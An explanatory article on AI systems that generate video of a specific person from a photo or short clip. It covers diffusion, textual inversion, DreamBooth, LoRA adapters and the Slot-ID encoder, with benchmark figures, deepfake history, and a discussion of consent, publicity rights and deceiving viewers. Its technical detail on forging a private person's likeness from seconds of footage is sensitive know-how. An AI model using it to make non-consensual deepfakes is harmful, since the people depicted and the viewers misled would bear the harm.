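# Video generators that learn a new person from a few clips: what they can do, and what consent to them means

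## How a video generator can be made to show a particular person

Personalised video generation uses an AI model to make new footage of a specific person from only a small sample of them. *Slot-ID* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts with one or two seconds of video of a person's face (17 to 33 frames) and reduces it to a handful of vectors, or lists of numbers. If a user then types a request for the person to tie their shoelaces, a large video model produces a short clip of a recognisable version of them looking down and doing so. The person need not be famous, and nobody trained the video model on them.

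Tying shoelaces is a useful test because the head has to tip forward. When Lai and colleagues gave the same request to Stand-In, which works from a single photograph, the head stayed upright and faced the camera, in a posture no real person would adopt. They chose the example to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how often the fault occurs.

The system converts footage of a person, called the reference clip, into a set of numbers called a person code. The code represents the person's likeness, which includes their recognisable face and, in some systems, their body, voice and manner. A person code is reusable. Slot-ID, for example, reads the reference clip once and can then use the code for any number of later requests.

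### What the generator does

Slot-ID is built on Wan, an openly released video generator from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its technical report, *Wan* (2025), describes a form of diffusion that many current systems use. A network learns to remove noise that has been added to videos, then makes new video by starting from pure noise and removing it.

Raw video contains too much data for a generator to work on directly. A five-second clip at 1280 by 720 pixels has 81 frames and about 224 million colour values. An encoder network compresses the clip fourfold in time and eightfold along each side of the picture, keeping 16 numbers at every remaining point, which leaves about 4.8 million. The space of all such compressed descriptions is called latent space. The generator works in this space, and a decoder turns the result back into frames.

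Training goes as follows. The computer takes the compressed version of a real clip, x₁, and a block of random noise of the same size, x₀, and mixes them in some proportion t:

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The mixture is pure noise, x₀, at t = 0 and the clean clip, x₁, at t = 1. The network receives the mixture, t and a written caption, and predicts x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the clip. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction over a vast number of clips, until the network can predict well for mixtures it was not trained on.

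To make a new video, the computer starts at t = 0 with only fresh noise. The network predicts a direction, the computer moves the latent video a little way in that direction, and the network predicts again. Wan typically takes about 50 of these steps. Diffusion systems such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 work on the whole sequence at once instead of drawing one frame after another (MIT, *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds*, 2025). In *PersonalVideo*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2024) looked at the intermediate stages in an earlier generator and found that the layout and the movement of a person's hand settle early, while the details of appearance arrive late. They therefore insert a person's identity only in the last quarter of the steps, where it disturbs the movement least.

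The user's words guide the video through embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word, an image or a face, and similar things get similar vectors. The embeddings of "shoe" and "boot" are close together, and that of "thunder" is far from both. A text encoder splits the user's request into words and pieces of words and turns each into a vector, called a token. Wan's sequence is 512 tokens long. At every step, the network compares each region of the latent video with the tokens and mixes them into that region, giving more weight to those that match it best. Roughly, the region that is turning into hands takes most from "shoelaces", and the background takes most from "kitchen".

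### Why a description is not enough

None of this lets a user ask for a private person by name, because the generator has not been trained on footage captioned with that name. Celebrities are a partial exception. Wan's developers built a model to caption its training videos and taught it to recognise celebrities, landmarks and film characters, using a collection of thousands of identities. The captions can therefore name a celebrity who appears in a video, and the generator can learn to connect the name with the face.

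Describing the nurse works only slightly better. "A woman of about forty with short grey hair and a narrow chin" fits a great many women, and adding detail reduces that number but doesn't specify one face. Because every run starts from fresh noise, the generator is likely to produce a different woman each time.

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, tried something similar with household objects and an image generator. They showed annotators four pictures of an object and asked for descriptions, of at most 12 or at most 30 words, from which an artist could recreate it. From these descriptions, the generator got the most prominent features right but lost finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. Then, without changing the generator, they used a computer to search for a new embedding, one that belongs to no existing word. The search looked for numbers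 that would make the generator recreate three to five pictures of the object when given the sentence "A photo of S\*", where S\* is the invented word. The invented word recovered details that the descriptions had missed, although the results were still variations on the object, not exact copies. Gal and colleagues made this comparison by eye, and a face is a stricter test because people notice small errors in faces.

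Still, the experiment shows that the generator could already draw something very close to that teapot but lacked an input that would produce it. Many possible embeddings lie between those of English words, which leaves room for such an input.

Slot-ID represents a person with eight tokens, six made from the reference clip and two from a clear frontal frame. It places them before the text tokens, where they work much like extra words in the request. A further summary vector adjusts the network's inner layers. Wan's own weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. Lai and colleagues trained only some small additions, once, on footage of many people, so a new person can be added without further training. Other systems train on the particular person, and some store the result as an adapter, a small file of added weights.

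Either way, the code is much smaller than the generator. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) reports that a learned word for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, takes up about 30 KB, while a copy of the whole model retrained on one subject takes up more than 5 GB. Anyone can email a 30 KB file, and it works with any other copy of the same generator.

### Face swapping, lip-syncing and full generation

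A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, video or recording of a real person. The word covers several techniques, which differ in how much of the result is real footage.

Face swapping needs a recording of somebody else. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as transferring one person's identity onto another person's image while keeping the image's original pose, expression, lighting and background. A forger who wants to show the nurse tying her shoelaces must first find film of someone else tying shoelaces.

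*BabelFake* (2026) defines lip-syncing as altering the mouth to match a new soundtrack while keeping the speaker's identity, so this method needs existing footage of the nurse. It defines portrait animation as generating an entire facial performance from one portrait. The movement can come from a video of someone else or from a recording of speech.

Full generation uses no recording of the event. The generator makes the body, clothes, room and movement, and the person code supplies the identity. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir, 2026) similarly sorts deepfakes by whether the software manipulates identity, facial movement or the entire picture.

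Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that part of a person's pulse signal survives a face swap. Each heartbeat changes the colour of the skin very slightly, so software can estimate a pulse from ordinary video. The researchers used recordings of 81 people who had worn pulse sensors. On the untouched videos, the estimated heart rate differed from the sensor's by about 3 beats a minute on average. The error rose to about 6 after a face swap, and to more than 12 when software re-animated a person's face with someone else's movements. A researcher who suspects a face swap can also look for the original film and compare the two, which is impossible for a fully generated scene because it has no original.

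### From face swaps to person codes

In 2016 the Face2Face system transferred expressions from one face to another using a 3D model of the head, an approach *Why Fake?* (2026) credits it with pioneering. Late in 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces, and on 11 December *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (Cole, 2017) reported on one that used the face of the actor Gal Gadot. The method used one encoder for both the performer and the celebrity, and a separate decoder for each. Running the performer's frames through the encoder and then the celebrity's decoder produced the celebrity's face with the performer's expressions. According to Li and colleagues' face-swapping survey, the method had to be trained separately for every pair of people, and *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022) says such early methods needed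 a large amount of data on both. By mid-January 2018 enthusiasts had turned the method into an easy-to-use program, FakeApp, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. Later methods needed less footage. In 2019 researchers produced talking heads from a few photographs, or even one, after long preliminary training on other people. In 2020 SimSwap swapped faces between people who were not in its training data. *DeepFaceLab* (2020), published that May, describes a face-swapping program that still trained on the people concerned but needed only a source video and a destination video, whose expressions did not have to match.

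Full generation of a chosen person grew out of work on still images, beginning with the invented words of August 2022. By November 2024, Li and colleagues' *PersonalVideo* could make video from a single photograph, but it still had to train on each new person. Wan's technical report followed in March 2025. The technique reached a consumer app on 30 September 2025, when OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a feature that placed users in any generated scene, with their own voice, after one short recording. OpenAI's Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Slot-ID, which appeared in January 2026, did not need training on the individual. In May 2026 Google announced Gemini Omni, whose avatars required users to record themselves reading numbers aloud, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*. Personal avatars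 came to Google Vids, the company's video editor, on 16 July 2026 (Luk, 2026, *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates*). On 3 November, *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier* (Mehta, 2026) reported that users could now make an avatar with a stock voice from one uploaded photo. On 17 November, Google (2026) made personal avatars free for everyone, using a selfie and a voice recording.

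### Agreement, legal right and deception

People arguing about such videos often confuse three questions: whether the person agreed, whether the person has a legal right over the use, and whether viewers are deceived.

The sign-up steps in these products mainly concern whether the person has agreed. OpenAI used its recording partly to verify the user's identity, and promised that users alone would decide who could use their likeness and could withdraw access at any time. An uploaded photograph is weaker evidence of agreement, since people hold photographs of one another. Research clips can be weaker evidence still. Lai and colleagues tested Slot-ID on YouTube videos under Creative Commons licences, which are granted by the copyright holder, who may not be the person on screen. Even clear permission does not help viewers recognise that the scene never happened.

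Suppose a shoe shop films a customer for two seconds, makes a person code from the clip, and runs an advertisement in which she ties a pair of its shoes. The shop states in a prominent caption that a computer made the footage and that she took no part, so viewers who read it are not deceived. But she did not agree, and she may well have a legal right to object, because many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image, voice and likeness.

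If the woman signs a release and the shop removes the caption saying the clip is generated, she has consented and probably given up her legal objection, but viewers will think they are watching a real customer. If a friend instead makes the captioned clip as a joke and earns nothing from it, viewers know what they are seeing, but she has not consented, and a right that covers only commercial use will not help her.

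## Training a generator on one person

Slot-ID needs no training on the person it depicts. Many earlier systems needed it, and some newer ones still use it because it can bring the result closer to the real face. In this process, called fine-tuning, engineers take a generator that has already learned from many people's footage and train it a little further on examples of one person.

Training a generator on a few pictures for long enough to capture a person's face can also capture other things in the pictures, such as a kitchen, a blue jumper or a tilt of the head. Photographs contain no movement, so a video generator trained on them tends to produce people who hardly move. Much of the work since 2019 has gone into learning the face without the setting, clothes, pose and stillness of the pictures.

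### Talking heads from a few frames

Before 2019, the most realistic systems for animating a head trained large networks separately for each person. This required several minutes of video or a large set of photographs, and hours of computing. Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues (2019) instead did most of the training on footage of other people, in *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models*. In their system, ordinary face-tracking software marks the facial features in a frame and joins them into a line drawing. The generator then turns the drawing into a photorealistic image of a particular person in that pose.

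A second network, the embedder E, supplies the identity. It converts each available frame x(t), together with its line drawing y(t), into a vector of 512 numbers, and the computer averages the vectors over all T frames:

e = (1/T) · Σ E(x(t), y(t))

Multiplying e by a learned matrix P gives the generator's person-specific parameters, ψ = P·e, which scale and shift the signals passing through its layers. The rest of the generator's 38 million parameters start out the same for everyone.

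Training starts with a large collection of talking-head videos. The computer picks a video, sets one frame aside, computes e from eight other frames, and has the generator reproduce the missing frame from a line drawing of it. It then adjusts the networks according to how much the result differs from the real frame. Another network learns to distinguish real frames from generated ones, which helps make the generator's output more realistic.

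For a new person, the computer could calculate e and ψ and start drawing without further training. Zakharov and colleagues found that this gave plausible pictures that often didn't look enough like the person. They therefore trained the generator for another 40 passes over that person's frames, starting from ψ = P·e and adjusting both the person-specific and the shared parameters. When they started from random values instead, they got no plausible pictures.

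Volunteers saw three pictures of the same person, two real and one generated by the system from 1, 8 or 32 frames, and tried to pick out the fake. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. They spotted the fine-tuned system's fakes 46% of the time when it had one frame, 39% with eight and 33% with 32. Fine-tuning took about 44, 85 and 258 seconds respectively on one graphics processor. A version of the system designed to skip fine-tuning needed less than a quarter of a second, and volunteers spotted its fakes 43%, 40% and 38% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore didn't make fakes harder to spot with one frame, and it clearly helped only with 32.

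At 32 frames, people found the fine-tuned pictures harder to identify as fake, but the version without fine-tuning scored higher on face similarity, 0.48 to 0.45. A face-recognition network produces this score by measuring how closely a generated face matches the real one. Later papers rely heavily on such scores.

The footage of other people seems to have mattered more than the footage of the person being imitated. When Zakharov and colleagues pre-trained on a collection about a tenth of the size, volunteers caught 62% of fakes made from one frame and 61% of those made from 32. The two collections also supplied different test videos, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people now need to supply so little footage because the generator has already learned most of what it needs from footage of others.

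The "indistinguishable from real" result at 32 frames applies only to small still pictures made from line drawings of the same person's own footage. Volunteers did not judge moving video. Drawings taken from somebody else's face produced a noticeable mismatch, and the drawings did not record where the eyes were looking. Fine-tuning also changed the whole generator, so each person required a separate copy of it.

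### Learning a word or retraining the model

In August 2022 two groups published ways to personalise image generators that work from text, and they made opposite choices about what to train. Gal and colleagues left the generator alone and searched for a new word, as in the teapot experiment. Their method is called textual inversion, and its search can be written as

v\* = arg min over v of E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖²

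Here z_t is a compressed picture of the object mixed with noise ε, c(y) is the encoded sentence containing the invented word, and v is that word's vector. The generator ε_θ predicts the noise. Wan instead predicts a direction from noise to picture, but the principle is the same. The generator's original training reduced the same error by adjusting its weights θ, but here only v changes.

The search starts from the vector of an ordinary word, such as "cat", and takes 5,000 steps, or roughly two hours on two graphics processors.

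A single vector holds little detail, and Gal and colleagues reported that it caught the general character of an object better than its precise shape. In their tests, adding a second and third vector did not improve the likeness and made the object harder to place in new scenes. They also found a trade-off that recurs throughout this work. A vector far from those of real words reproduces the reference pictures more accurately, but the generator then follows the rest of the sentence less closely. They considered the risk of forged pictures of private individuals and wrote that their model did not preserve identity well enough for this to be a concern. That was a fair description of textual inversion in 2022, but it soon stopped being true of personalised generators in general.

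Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, retrained the generator itself. They labelled three to five pictures of a dog, for example, with the phrase "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string of characters with little meaning, and trained every layer for about 1,000 steps. This took five minutes on one processor. The ordinary noun lets the generator use what it had already learned about dogs, including how they look from behind, even if all the photographs show the dog's face. A standard measure of resemblance was 0.74 with the correct noun, 0.45 with a wrong noun and 0.30 with none. A backpack labelled as a "can" sometimes came out cylindrical.

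Retraining on one dog damages the generator's idea of dogs in general. The word "dog" begins to produce this dog, and the dog begins to appear only in the poses of the photographs. To counter this, Ruiz and colleagues first had the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs, then mixed them into the training:

total error = error on the subject's pictures + λ · error on the ordinary dogs

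The constant λ sets the weight of the second part. Across 15 subjects, the remedy reduced the similarity between the subject and random members of its class from 0.66 to 0.49 and made pictures of the subject a little more varied, but resemblance to the real subject fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.68.

When 72 people compared the two methods, they judged DreamBooth's picture the better likeness in 68% of cases and textual inversion's in 22%. They judged that DreamBooth followed the written request better in 81% of cases and textual inversion in 12%. All 30 test subjects were objects or animals, so the study doesn't show how the methods compare on human faces, which viewers judge more strictly.

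DreamBooth could still reproduce its training photographs, especially when the request resembled their original setting. It could also mix a subject up with its surroundings, so that a backpack changed colour from one scene to the next. *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (Shrestha, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) shows a trade-off in training, using the request "a person as a top gun pilot". As training goes on, the face grows more like the subject's and the picture less like one of a pilot, so someone has to stop the training at the right moment. Because training changes every layer of the model, each new subject needs its own large file.

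### Adapters

*LoRA* (2021) had already introduced a way to avoid such large files, for language models. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. A generator's layers consist largely of matrices, big tables of numbers that multiply whatever passes through. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it, which it builds from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is 5,120 by 5,120, B is 5,120 by 16, and A is 16 by 5,120. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. A condenses the layer's 5,120 inputs into 16 numbers, and B expands those into 5,120 corrections to the output. The 16 is called the rank, and it limits the adapter to 16 independent ways of changing what the layer does.

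The number of values an adapter has to learn is the rank multiplied by the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). Here the rank is 16 and the layer has 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, which gives 16 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 163,840 values. The original matrix has 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400 values, so the adapter adds 0.625%.

A large generator might have 40 blocks with four such matrices in each. An adapter for all 160 matrices then holds 26.2 million numbers, the same number as a single original matrix. At two bytes each, they take up about 52 MB. Adapters for smaller generators can take up far less space. A rank-one adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 386,000 numbers and takes up 1.6 MB. Once the computer has added BA to W, the generator runs as fast as it did without the adapter.

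Like a learned word, an adapter works with any copy of its generator, which is why people can trade adapters of real individuals online.

A generator can still copy its examples when training changes fewer of its parameters. *Magic-Me* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with textual inversion on people. LoRA kept more of the face, but it picked up the look of the training photographs and followed prompts less closely.

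### Predicting the adapter

Even with adapters, each new person requires a new round of training. *HyperDreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a second network to predict the adapter's weights directly from one photograph of a face. A network that outputs the weights of another network is called a hypernetwork.

HyperDreamBooth first shrinks the LoRA adapter, because fewer numbers are easier to predict. It splits each of the adapter's thin matrices into a fixed random part and a much smaller learned part, which leaves about 30,000 numbers to predict, or 120 KB.

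The prediction got broad features right, such as hair colour, facial hair and skin colour, but missed fine detail. Ruiz and colleagues followed it with 40 steps of ordinary fine-tuning at a higher rank, which let the adapter store more detail but must also make it larger than 120 KB. The whole process took about 20 seconds. On a face-recognition score, the prediction alone reached 0.631, fine-tuning alone 0.647 and the two together 0.655. Those gaps are small, and the researchers cautioned that face-recognition networks work poorly on stylised pictures. In a study of 25 faces, people preferred HyperDreamBooth's likeness to DreamBooth's by 65% to 23%.

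To get this speed, the team first had to train the hypernetwork on finished adapters for a collection of 15,000 face images. Making those adapters took 50 days of computing on one graphics processor, according to Shrestha and colleagues.

Shrestha and colleagues removed both that preparation and the final tuning. They trained the hypernetwork directly on how well the adapted generator reproduced people's pictures. At first, the generator matched requests such as "a person wearing a santa hat" badly because it had fitted the input photograph too closely. Ordinary fine-tuning avoids this by stopping early, but a hypernetwork can't do that because it produces the whole adapter at once. So they added a penalty on the size of the numbers it predicts, which keeps the adapted generator close to the original. They also guided each picture with both generators, since the original follows requests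 better and the adapted one reproduces the face.

Their paper also offers some evidence on whether training on each subject is still worthwhile. They collected scores for four methods that normally skip this training, before and after about 100 steps of fine-tuning. All four gained in resemblance, by 0.025 to 0.076 on the scale used for DreamBooth, but three got slightly worse at following the request. The subjects were again everyday objects and animals. So in 2025 brief training could still improve a likeness, but it brought back a little of the earlier tendency to copy.

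### Why still photographs make stiff videos

Training a generator on one person is harder for video than for images. Early systems trained an image generator on photographs of the person, which most people have, then added a ready-made component that supplies motion. Magic-Me (Ma and colleagues) took this approach. It extended textual inversion from one learned token to several and found that this captured more of a person's face, although extra tokens had not improved the reproduction of objects in earlier work. The tokens take up 16 KB. To keep the background out of them, separate software outlines the person in each photograph, and the training ignores errors outside the outline.

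Full-length shots posed another difficulty. The generator works on a compressed picture, in which a distant face covers too few points to carry the features that make it recognisable. Magic-Me therefore generates a low-resolution video first, cuts out and enlarges the faces, regenerates them with the person's tokens, and pastes them back. Finally, it enlarges the whole video.

Magic-Me also shows a trade-off between steadiness and movement. If every frame starts from unrelated noise, a walking figure tends to wobble or break up. Ma and colleagues gave the starting noise of frames m and n a correlation of γ^|m−n|, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.1, neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.1 and frames two apart 0.01. Raising γ steadied the figure but reduced its movement, and at 0.2 the person stood almost still.

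In *PersonalVideo*, presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in 2025, Li and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to a mismatch between training and use. During training the system reconstructs still photographs, but afterwards it has to generate moving video from pure noise. Training on stills makes the generator produce less motion and follow the prompt less closely.

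*MagicID* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured two effects of the mismatch. With conventional training, the face matched the reference less closely as videos got longer, and the videos showed less movement as training went on.

### Training on the generator's own videos

Both papers respond by judging the videos the generator makes, whereas earlier methods had it reconstruct photographs. In PersonalVideo, the generator starts from noise and makes a complete video of the person doing something. The training program picks a random frame, crops the face, and uses a face-recognition network to compare it with the reference photograph. The program then adjusts a LoRA-style adapter to increase the similarity.

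If that were the only goal, training could improve the face at the expense of everything else. A second score therefore compares the generator's videos with those of the original generator. Another network rates how well individual frames match the request, and training keeps the pattern of ratings close to the original's. The requests don't have to describe the photographs, so a language model wrote 50 varied ones, such as playing the violin or smiling on a beach.

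In the 2024 preprint, Li and colleagues report a face similarity of 0.46 from training on an image generator and 0.61 from training on the video generator's own output. Without the varied requests, similarity fell to 0.56 and the videos followed instructions less well. Using the adapter in only the last quarter of the denoising steps, rather than in all of them, raised the motion score from 13.9 to 18.0 with no loss of likeness.

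On one processor, this version of the system took about 400 steps to learn a token for the person and 400 more to train the adapter. A fast variant of the generator kept the computation manageable by making each practice video in four denoising steps. The finished videos were 16 frames long, or two seconds.

MagicID uses comparisons between pairs of videos, a technique developers first used widely to train language models on human preferences. After 1,000 steps of conventional fine-tuning, it makes 100 videos with the adapted generator and 20 with the original. It also turns each reference photograph into a video with no motion. Software then scores every video for likeness, movement and fit to the request.

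The pairs come in two kinds. The first teaches the generator what the person looks like, by pairing a still photograph of them, treated as the better video, with a clip from the original generator, which was not trained on that person. The second kind teaches the generator to produce movement while preserving the face. For these pairs, the software chooses as the better video one that no other generated video beats on all three scores, and takes the worse one from the bottom of the ranking.

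Training then reduces

loss = −log σ(β · [Δ(w) − Δ(l)]), where Δ(v) = log(p_θ(v) / p_ref(v))

Here w is the better video of a pair and l is the worse. p_θ(v) is the probability that the generator being trained produces video v, and p_ref(v) is the same probability for a fixed earlier version. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the generator may move from the earlier version. The loss falls as the better video becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a whole video, so Li and colleagues estimate them from how well each version of the generator removes noise from the video.

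The identity pairs mainly improved face similarity, while the other pairs improved motion. Conventional training gave a face similarity of 0.28 and a motion score of 5.7. Adding the identity pairs raised similarity to 0.61 but motion only to 7.4. Using both kinds of pair raised motion to 14.4 and left similarity almost unchanged at 0.60. This took 5,000 further training steps, many more than PersonalVideo used. The resulting videos were 61 frames long at 1280 by 720 pixels.

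The table gives the scores each team reported for its own system and four others. ID-Animator and ConsisID do not train on the individual.

| System | Trains on the person | Face similarity, PersonalVideo test | Motion, PersonalVideo test | Face similarity, MagicID test | Motion, MagicID test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth with LoRA | yes | 0.43 | 13.9 | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| Magic-Me | yes | 0.51 | 11.9 | 0.32 | 5.3 |
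| ID-Animator | no | 0.44 | 14.3 | 0.43 | 10.3 |
| ConsisID | no | 0.53 | 15.2 | 0.48 | 9.3 |
| PersonalVideo | yes | 0.62 | 17.8 | – | – |
| MagicID | yes | – | – | 0.60 | 14.4 |

The PersonalVideo test covered 1,000 videos of 20 people, and the MagicID test used 40 people and 40 requests. Both teams measured likeness with a different face-recognition network from the one they trained with, which makes it less likely that the adapter had only learned to score well on one network. Small panels of 15 and 25 people also preferred the new systems.

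These scores still call for caution. The same first author led both projects, and each team ran the comparison that its own system won. The scores for DreamBooth with LoRA differ widely between the two tests, although both papers name HunyuanVideo as the underlying generator. The PersonalVideo preprint also lists these scores for its own system, Magic-Me and the LoRA baseline, but names an older generator, AnimateDiff, so it is unclear which generator they describe. The ranking within each test is better evidence than any single score.

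Neither system can put two chosen people in the same video. In both tests, ConsisID, which never trains on the individual, beat both Magic-Me and DreamBooth with LoRA on likeness and movement. By 2025, conventional fine-tuning on someone's photos no longer guaranteed a better likeness than giving a network just one photo.

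## Extracting a person's code from a clip without further training

ConsisID can beat systems trained on the individual because its developers trained it beforehand on footage of other people. Its identity encoder is a network that turns a photo or clip of any person into a person code in one pass, so adding someone new takes little longer than processing the photo or clip.

Developers train an identity encoder on pairs of samples from the same person. Each pair has a reference, such as a face cropped from a video, and a target, which may be a clip from elsewhere in the same video. The encoder turns the reference into a code, and the generator uses the code and a written caption to remove noise from the target. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the generator's error. Noise hides the face in the target, so the code helps only if it carries information about the person's appearance. After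 training on enough people, the encoder can extract the same kind of information from the face of someone who wasn't in the training data.

This moves the work of training from the user to the developer. *Lynx* (Sang, Zhi and colleagues) describes a ByteDance system trained on 50.2 million pairs using 128 graphics processors. When one of its networks started from random values, the videos did not resemble the reference even after long training. Starting it instead from the weights of InstantID, an earlier system for still images, produced recognisable faces after 10,000 steps.

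Many encoders begin with a face-recognition network such as ArcFace, which describes a face with 512 numbers. ArcFace is trained to give similar numbers to photos of the same person and different numbers to photos of different people, so the numbers depend little on pose, expression or lighting. They also lose fine detail. Other systems use the compressed picture from the generator's own encoder. This keeps freckles and moles, but it also keeps the pose, lighting and background, which the generator tends to copy into the new video. *Spatial-Temporal Decoupled Reference Conditioning for Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing systems along these lines. ConsisID, which treats coarse and fine facial detail separately, uses compact features. Phantom feeds the compressed picture to the generator alongside the noisy video. Slot-ID also starts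 from compressed frames but condenses them into a few tokens.

### How Slot-ID turns a clip into tokens

Software first finds the face in the reference clip and crops a steady square around it. Lai and colleagues shortened a clip rather than include blurry frames. Wan's encoder then compresses the frames fourfold in time, so a 33-frame clip becomes about nine slices.

The computer subtracts each slice from the one after it:

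Δz_t = z_t − z_(t−1), with Δz_1 = 0

Here z_t is slice t. The difference is close to zero where the face is still and larger where it moves, such as at the corners of the mouth when the person smiles. The computer stacks the differences on the slices, cuts the stack into small blocks of space and time, and turns each block into a token. Two layers of attention then combine information across the tokens.

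The result is a long list of tokens with a great deal of repetition, since neighbouring frames look almost the same. Slot-ID condenses the list with six vectors called slots. Their starting values come from training and are the same for every person. The computer scores how well each slot matches each token:

A = Q·Xᵀ / √D

Q holds the six slots, X holds the clip's tokens, and D is the number of values in each slot or token. A score is high when a slot and a token have large values in the same positions. Dividing by √D keeps the scores from growing with D.

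Ordinary attention would turn each slot's scores into percentages separately. Several slots could then settle on the same few conspicuous tokens and leave the rest of the clip almost unused. Slot-ID instead uses a balancing procedure named after the mathematician Richard Sinkhorn:

P = diag(u) · exp(A/τ) · diag(v)

The exponential makes every score positive. The computer then multiplies each slot's row by one constant (from u) and each token's column by another (from v). It finds these constants by correcting the rows, then the columns, and repeating until all slots have nearly the same total and all tokens have nearly the same total. The temperature τ controls how sharply the procedure favours high scores. Lai and colleagues lowered it during training so that the slots drew on the clip broadly at first and more selectively later.

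Suppose there are only two slots and two tokens. After the exponential, the first slot's scores for the tokens are 9 and 1, and the second slot's are 4 and 4. Ordinary attention gives the first slot 90% of the first token and 10% of the second, and gives the second slot 50% of each, so the first token gets far more weight overall. Balancing changes the mixtures to 75% and 25% for the first slot and 25% and 75% for the second. The second slot scored both tokens equally, but it ends up with most of the second token because the first slot has used most of the first.

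Each slot then collects its share of the clip, and the computer updates the slots:

U = P·X
Q_new = GRU(U, Q_old)

U contains the six mixtures. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a small network that controls how much of the old slot to keep and how much of the new mixture to add. The comparison runs three times. The slots contain information about this particular person only from the second round on, so the matching can then become more specific. A final layer converts the slots into six tokens.

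For the two tokens that come from a frontal frame, software picks a sharp one with a neutral expression and removes the background. The generator receives both sets of tokens, weighted by a number w between 0 and 1:

person code = [w · image tokens ; (1 − w) · clip tokens]

The weight w starts high and falls as the generator removes noise, so the portrait has more influence early on and the clip has more later, when the details of appearance settle. The same weight blends two summary vectors, one from the portrait and one from the clip, which adjust the second half of the generator's layers.

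Lai and colleagues trained on target clips of 65 frames. Where possible, they took the reference from a different part of the same source video, so that the encoder couldn't do well by simply storing the target. They trained both the encoder and small LoRA adapters in the layers where Wan takes in text, which are the same for every person.

### What the clip adds

On the team's own test, Slot-ID reached a face similarity of 0.729. The nearest competitors were Phantom's 14-billion-parameter version, at 0.699, and Stand-In, at 0.697. ConsisID scored 0.418. Slot-ID scored 0.634 for following the written request, slightly below a smaller version of Phantom, which scored best at 0.643.

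More than 50 people also rated videos of 15 subjects on five-point scales. They gave Slot-ID 3.837 for resemblance and Phantom-14B 3.462. Slot-ID led by more on visual quality, 3.890 to 3.345.

These comparisons favour Slot-ID in two ways. It worked from a clip, while the systems built for images got a single frame of it. Lai and colleagues also chose requests with a lot of movement or a change of viewpoint, where a clip should help most. That is a fair way to show the benefit of a clip, but a user who wants a person to face the camera and talk may see less of it.

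Their experiments on Slot-ID itself are better evidence, because they retrained each version with the same data and settings. Face similarity was 0.642 with only the portrait tokens. It rose to 0.658 when they repeated the portrait to make a motionless "video", which gave the system all its slots but no new information about the person. Using the real clip raised it to 0.729, so most of the improvement came from the footage rather than the extra tokens.

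The way the system condenses the clip matters even more.

| Version of Slot-ID | Face similarity |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.729 |
| Without the frame differences | 0.711 |
| Portrait only, no clip | 0.642 |
| Clip averaged by a simpler network | 0.622 |
| Ordinary attention instead of balanced | 0.517 |
| One round of matching instead of three | 0.405 |

The last three versions had the clip and still did worse than the version with only a portrait. Lai and colleagues say this is because averaging blurs the fine features that distinguish one person from another, and because ordinary attention becomes unstable when many frames are nearly alike. Shuffling the frames also made the face less stable, so their order carries some information.

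Once the system is trained, generating a video takes only 5.1% longer than with Wan alone and needs about 2 GB more memory.

Slot-ID handles one person at a time. It needs a fairly clean clip and becomes less reliable when something covers much of the face or when the video is very long. The reference is a crop of the face, so the code contains little or nothing about the person's build and nothing about their voice.

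### How small the code is

Lai and colleagues say that their tokens match the width of Wan's own conditioning, without giving a figure. Sang and colleagues use tokens of 5,120 numbers with the same 14-billion-parameter version of Wan, so it is reasonable to assume that Slot-ID does too. At two bytes per number, the eight tokens take up

8 × 5,120 × 2 = 81,920 bytes

or about 82 KB. The 52 MB adapter worked out in the previous section is 640 times larger. Storing the two summary vectors as well would bring the code to about 102 KB. A million such codes would fit on an ordinary portable hard drive.

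The code is useless to other video generators, and even to a copy of Wan without Slot-ID's adapters. Its numbers have no standard meaning, and the generator can use them only because the encoder and the adapters were trained together. This is a weak safeguard, because anyone who still has the original clip can put it through a different encoder, and researchers have also found ways to translate one network's description of a face into another's.

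### Systems that use one photo or several

Most systems still use a single photo. Lynx processes it in two ways. It turns the 512 numbers from a face-recognition network into 16 tokens, and it runs the photo through a frozen copy of Wan and feeds the outputs of every layer into the video being generated. With the tokens alone, face similarity was 0.655, but the videos matched the prompts poorly and exaggerated the person's hairstyle. With the Wan outputs alone, similarity was 0.523. With both, it was 0.699.

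A good likeness did not guarantee a believable scene. In one of Lynx's videos a train moves backwards before going forwards, and in another a person plays the violin without the bow touching the strings. Sang and colleagues attribute such errors partly to Wan and partly to the identity information, which can make them worse.

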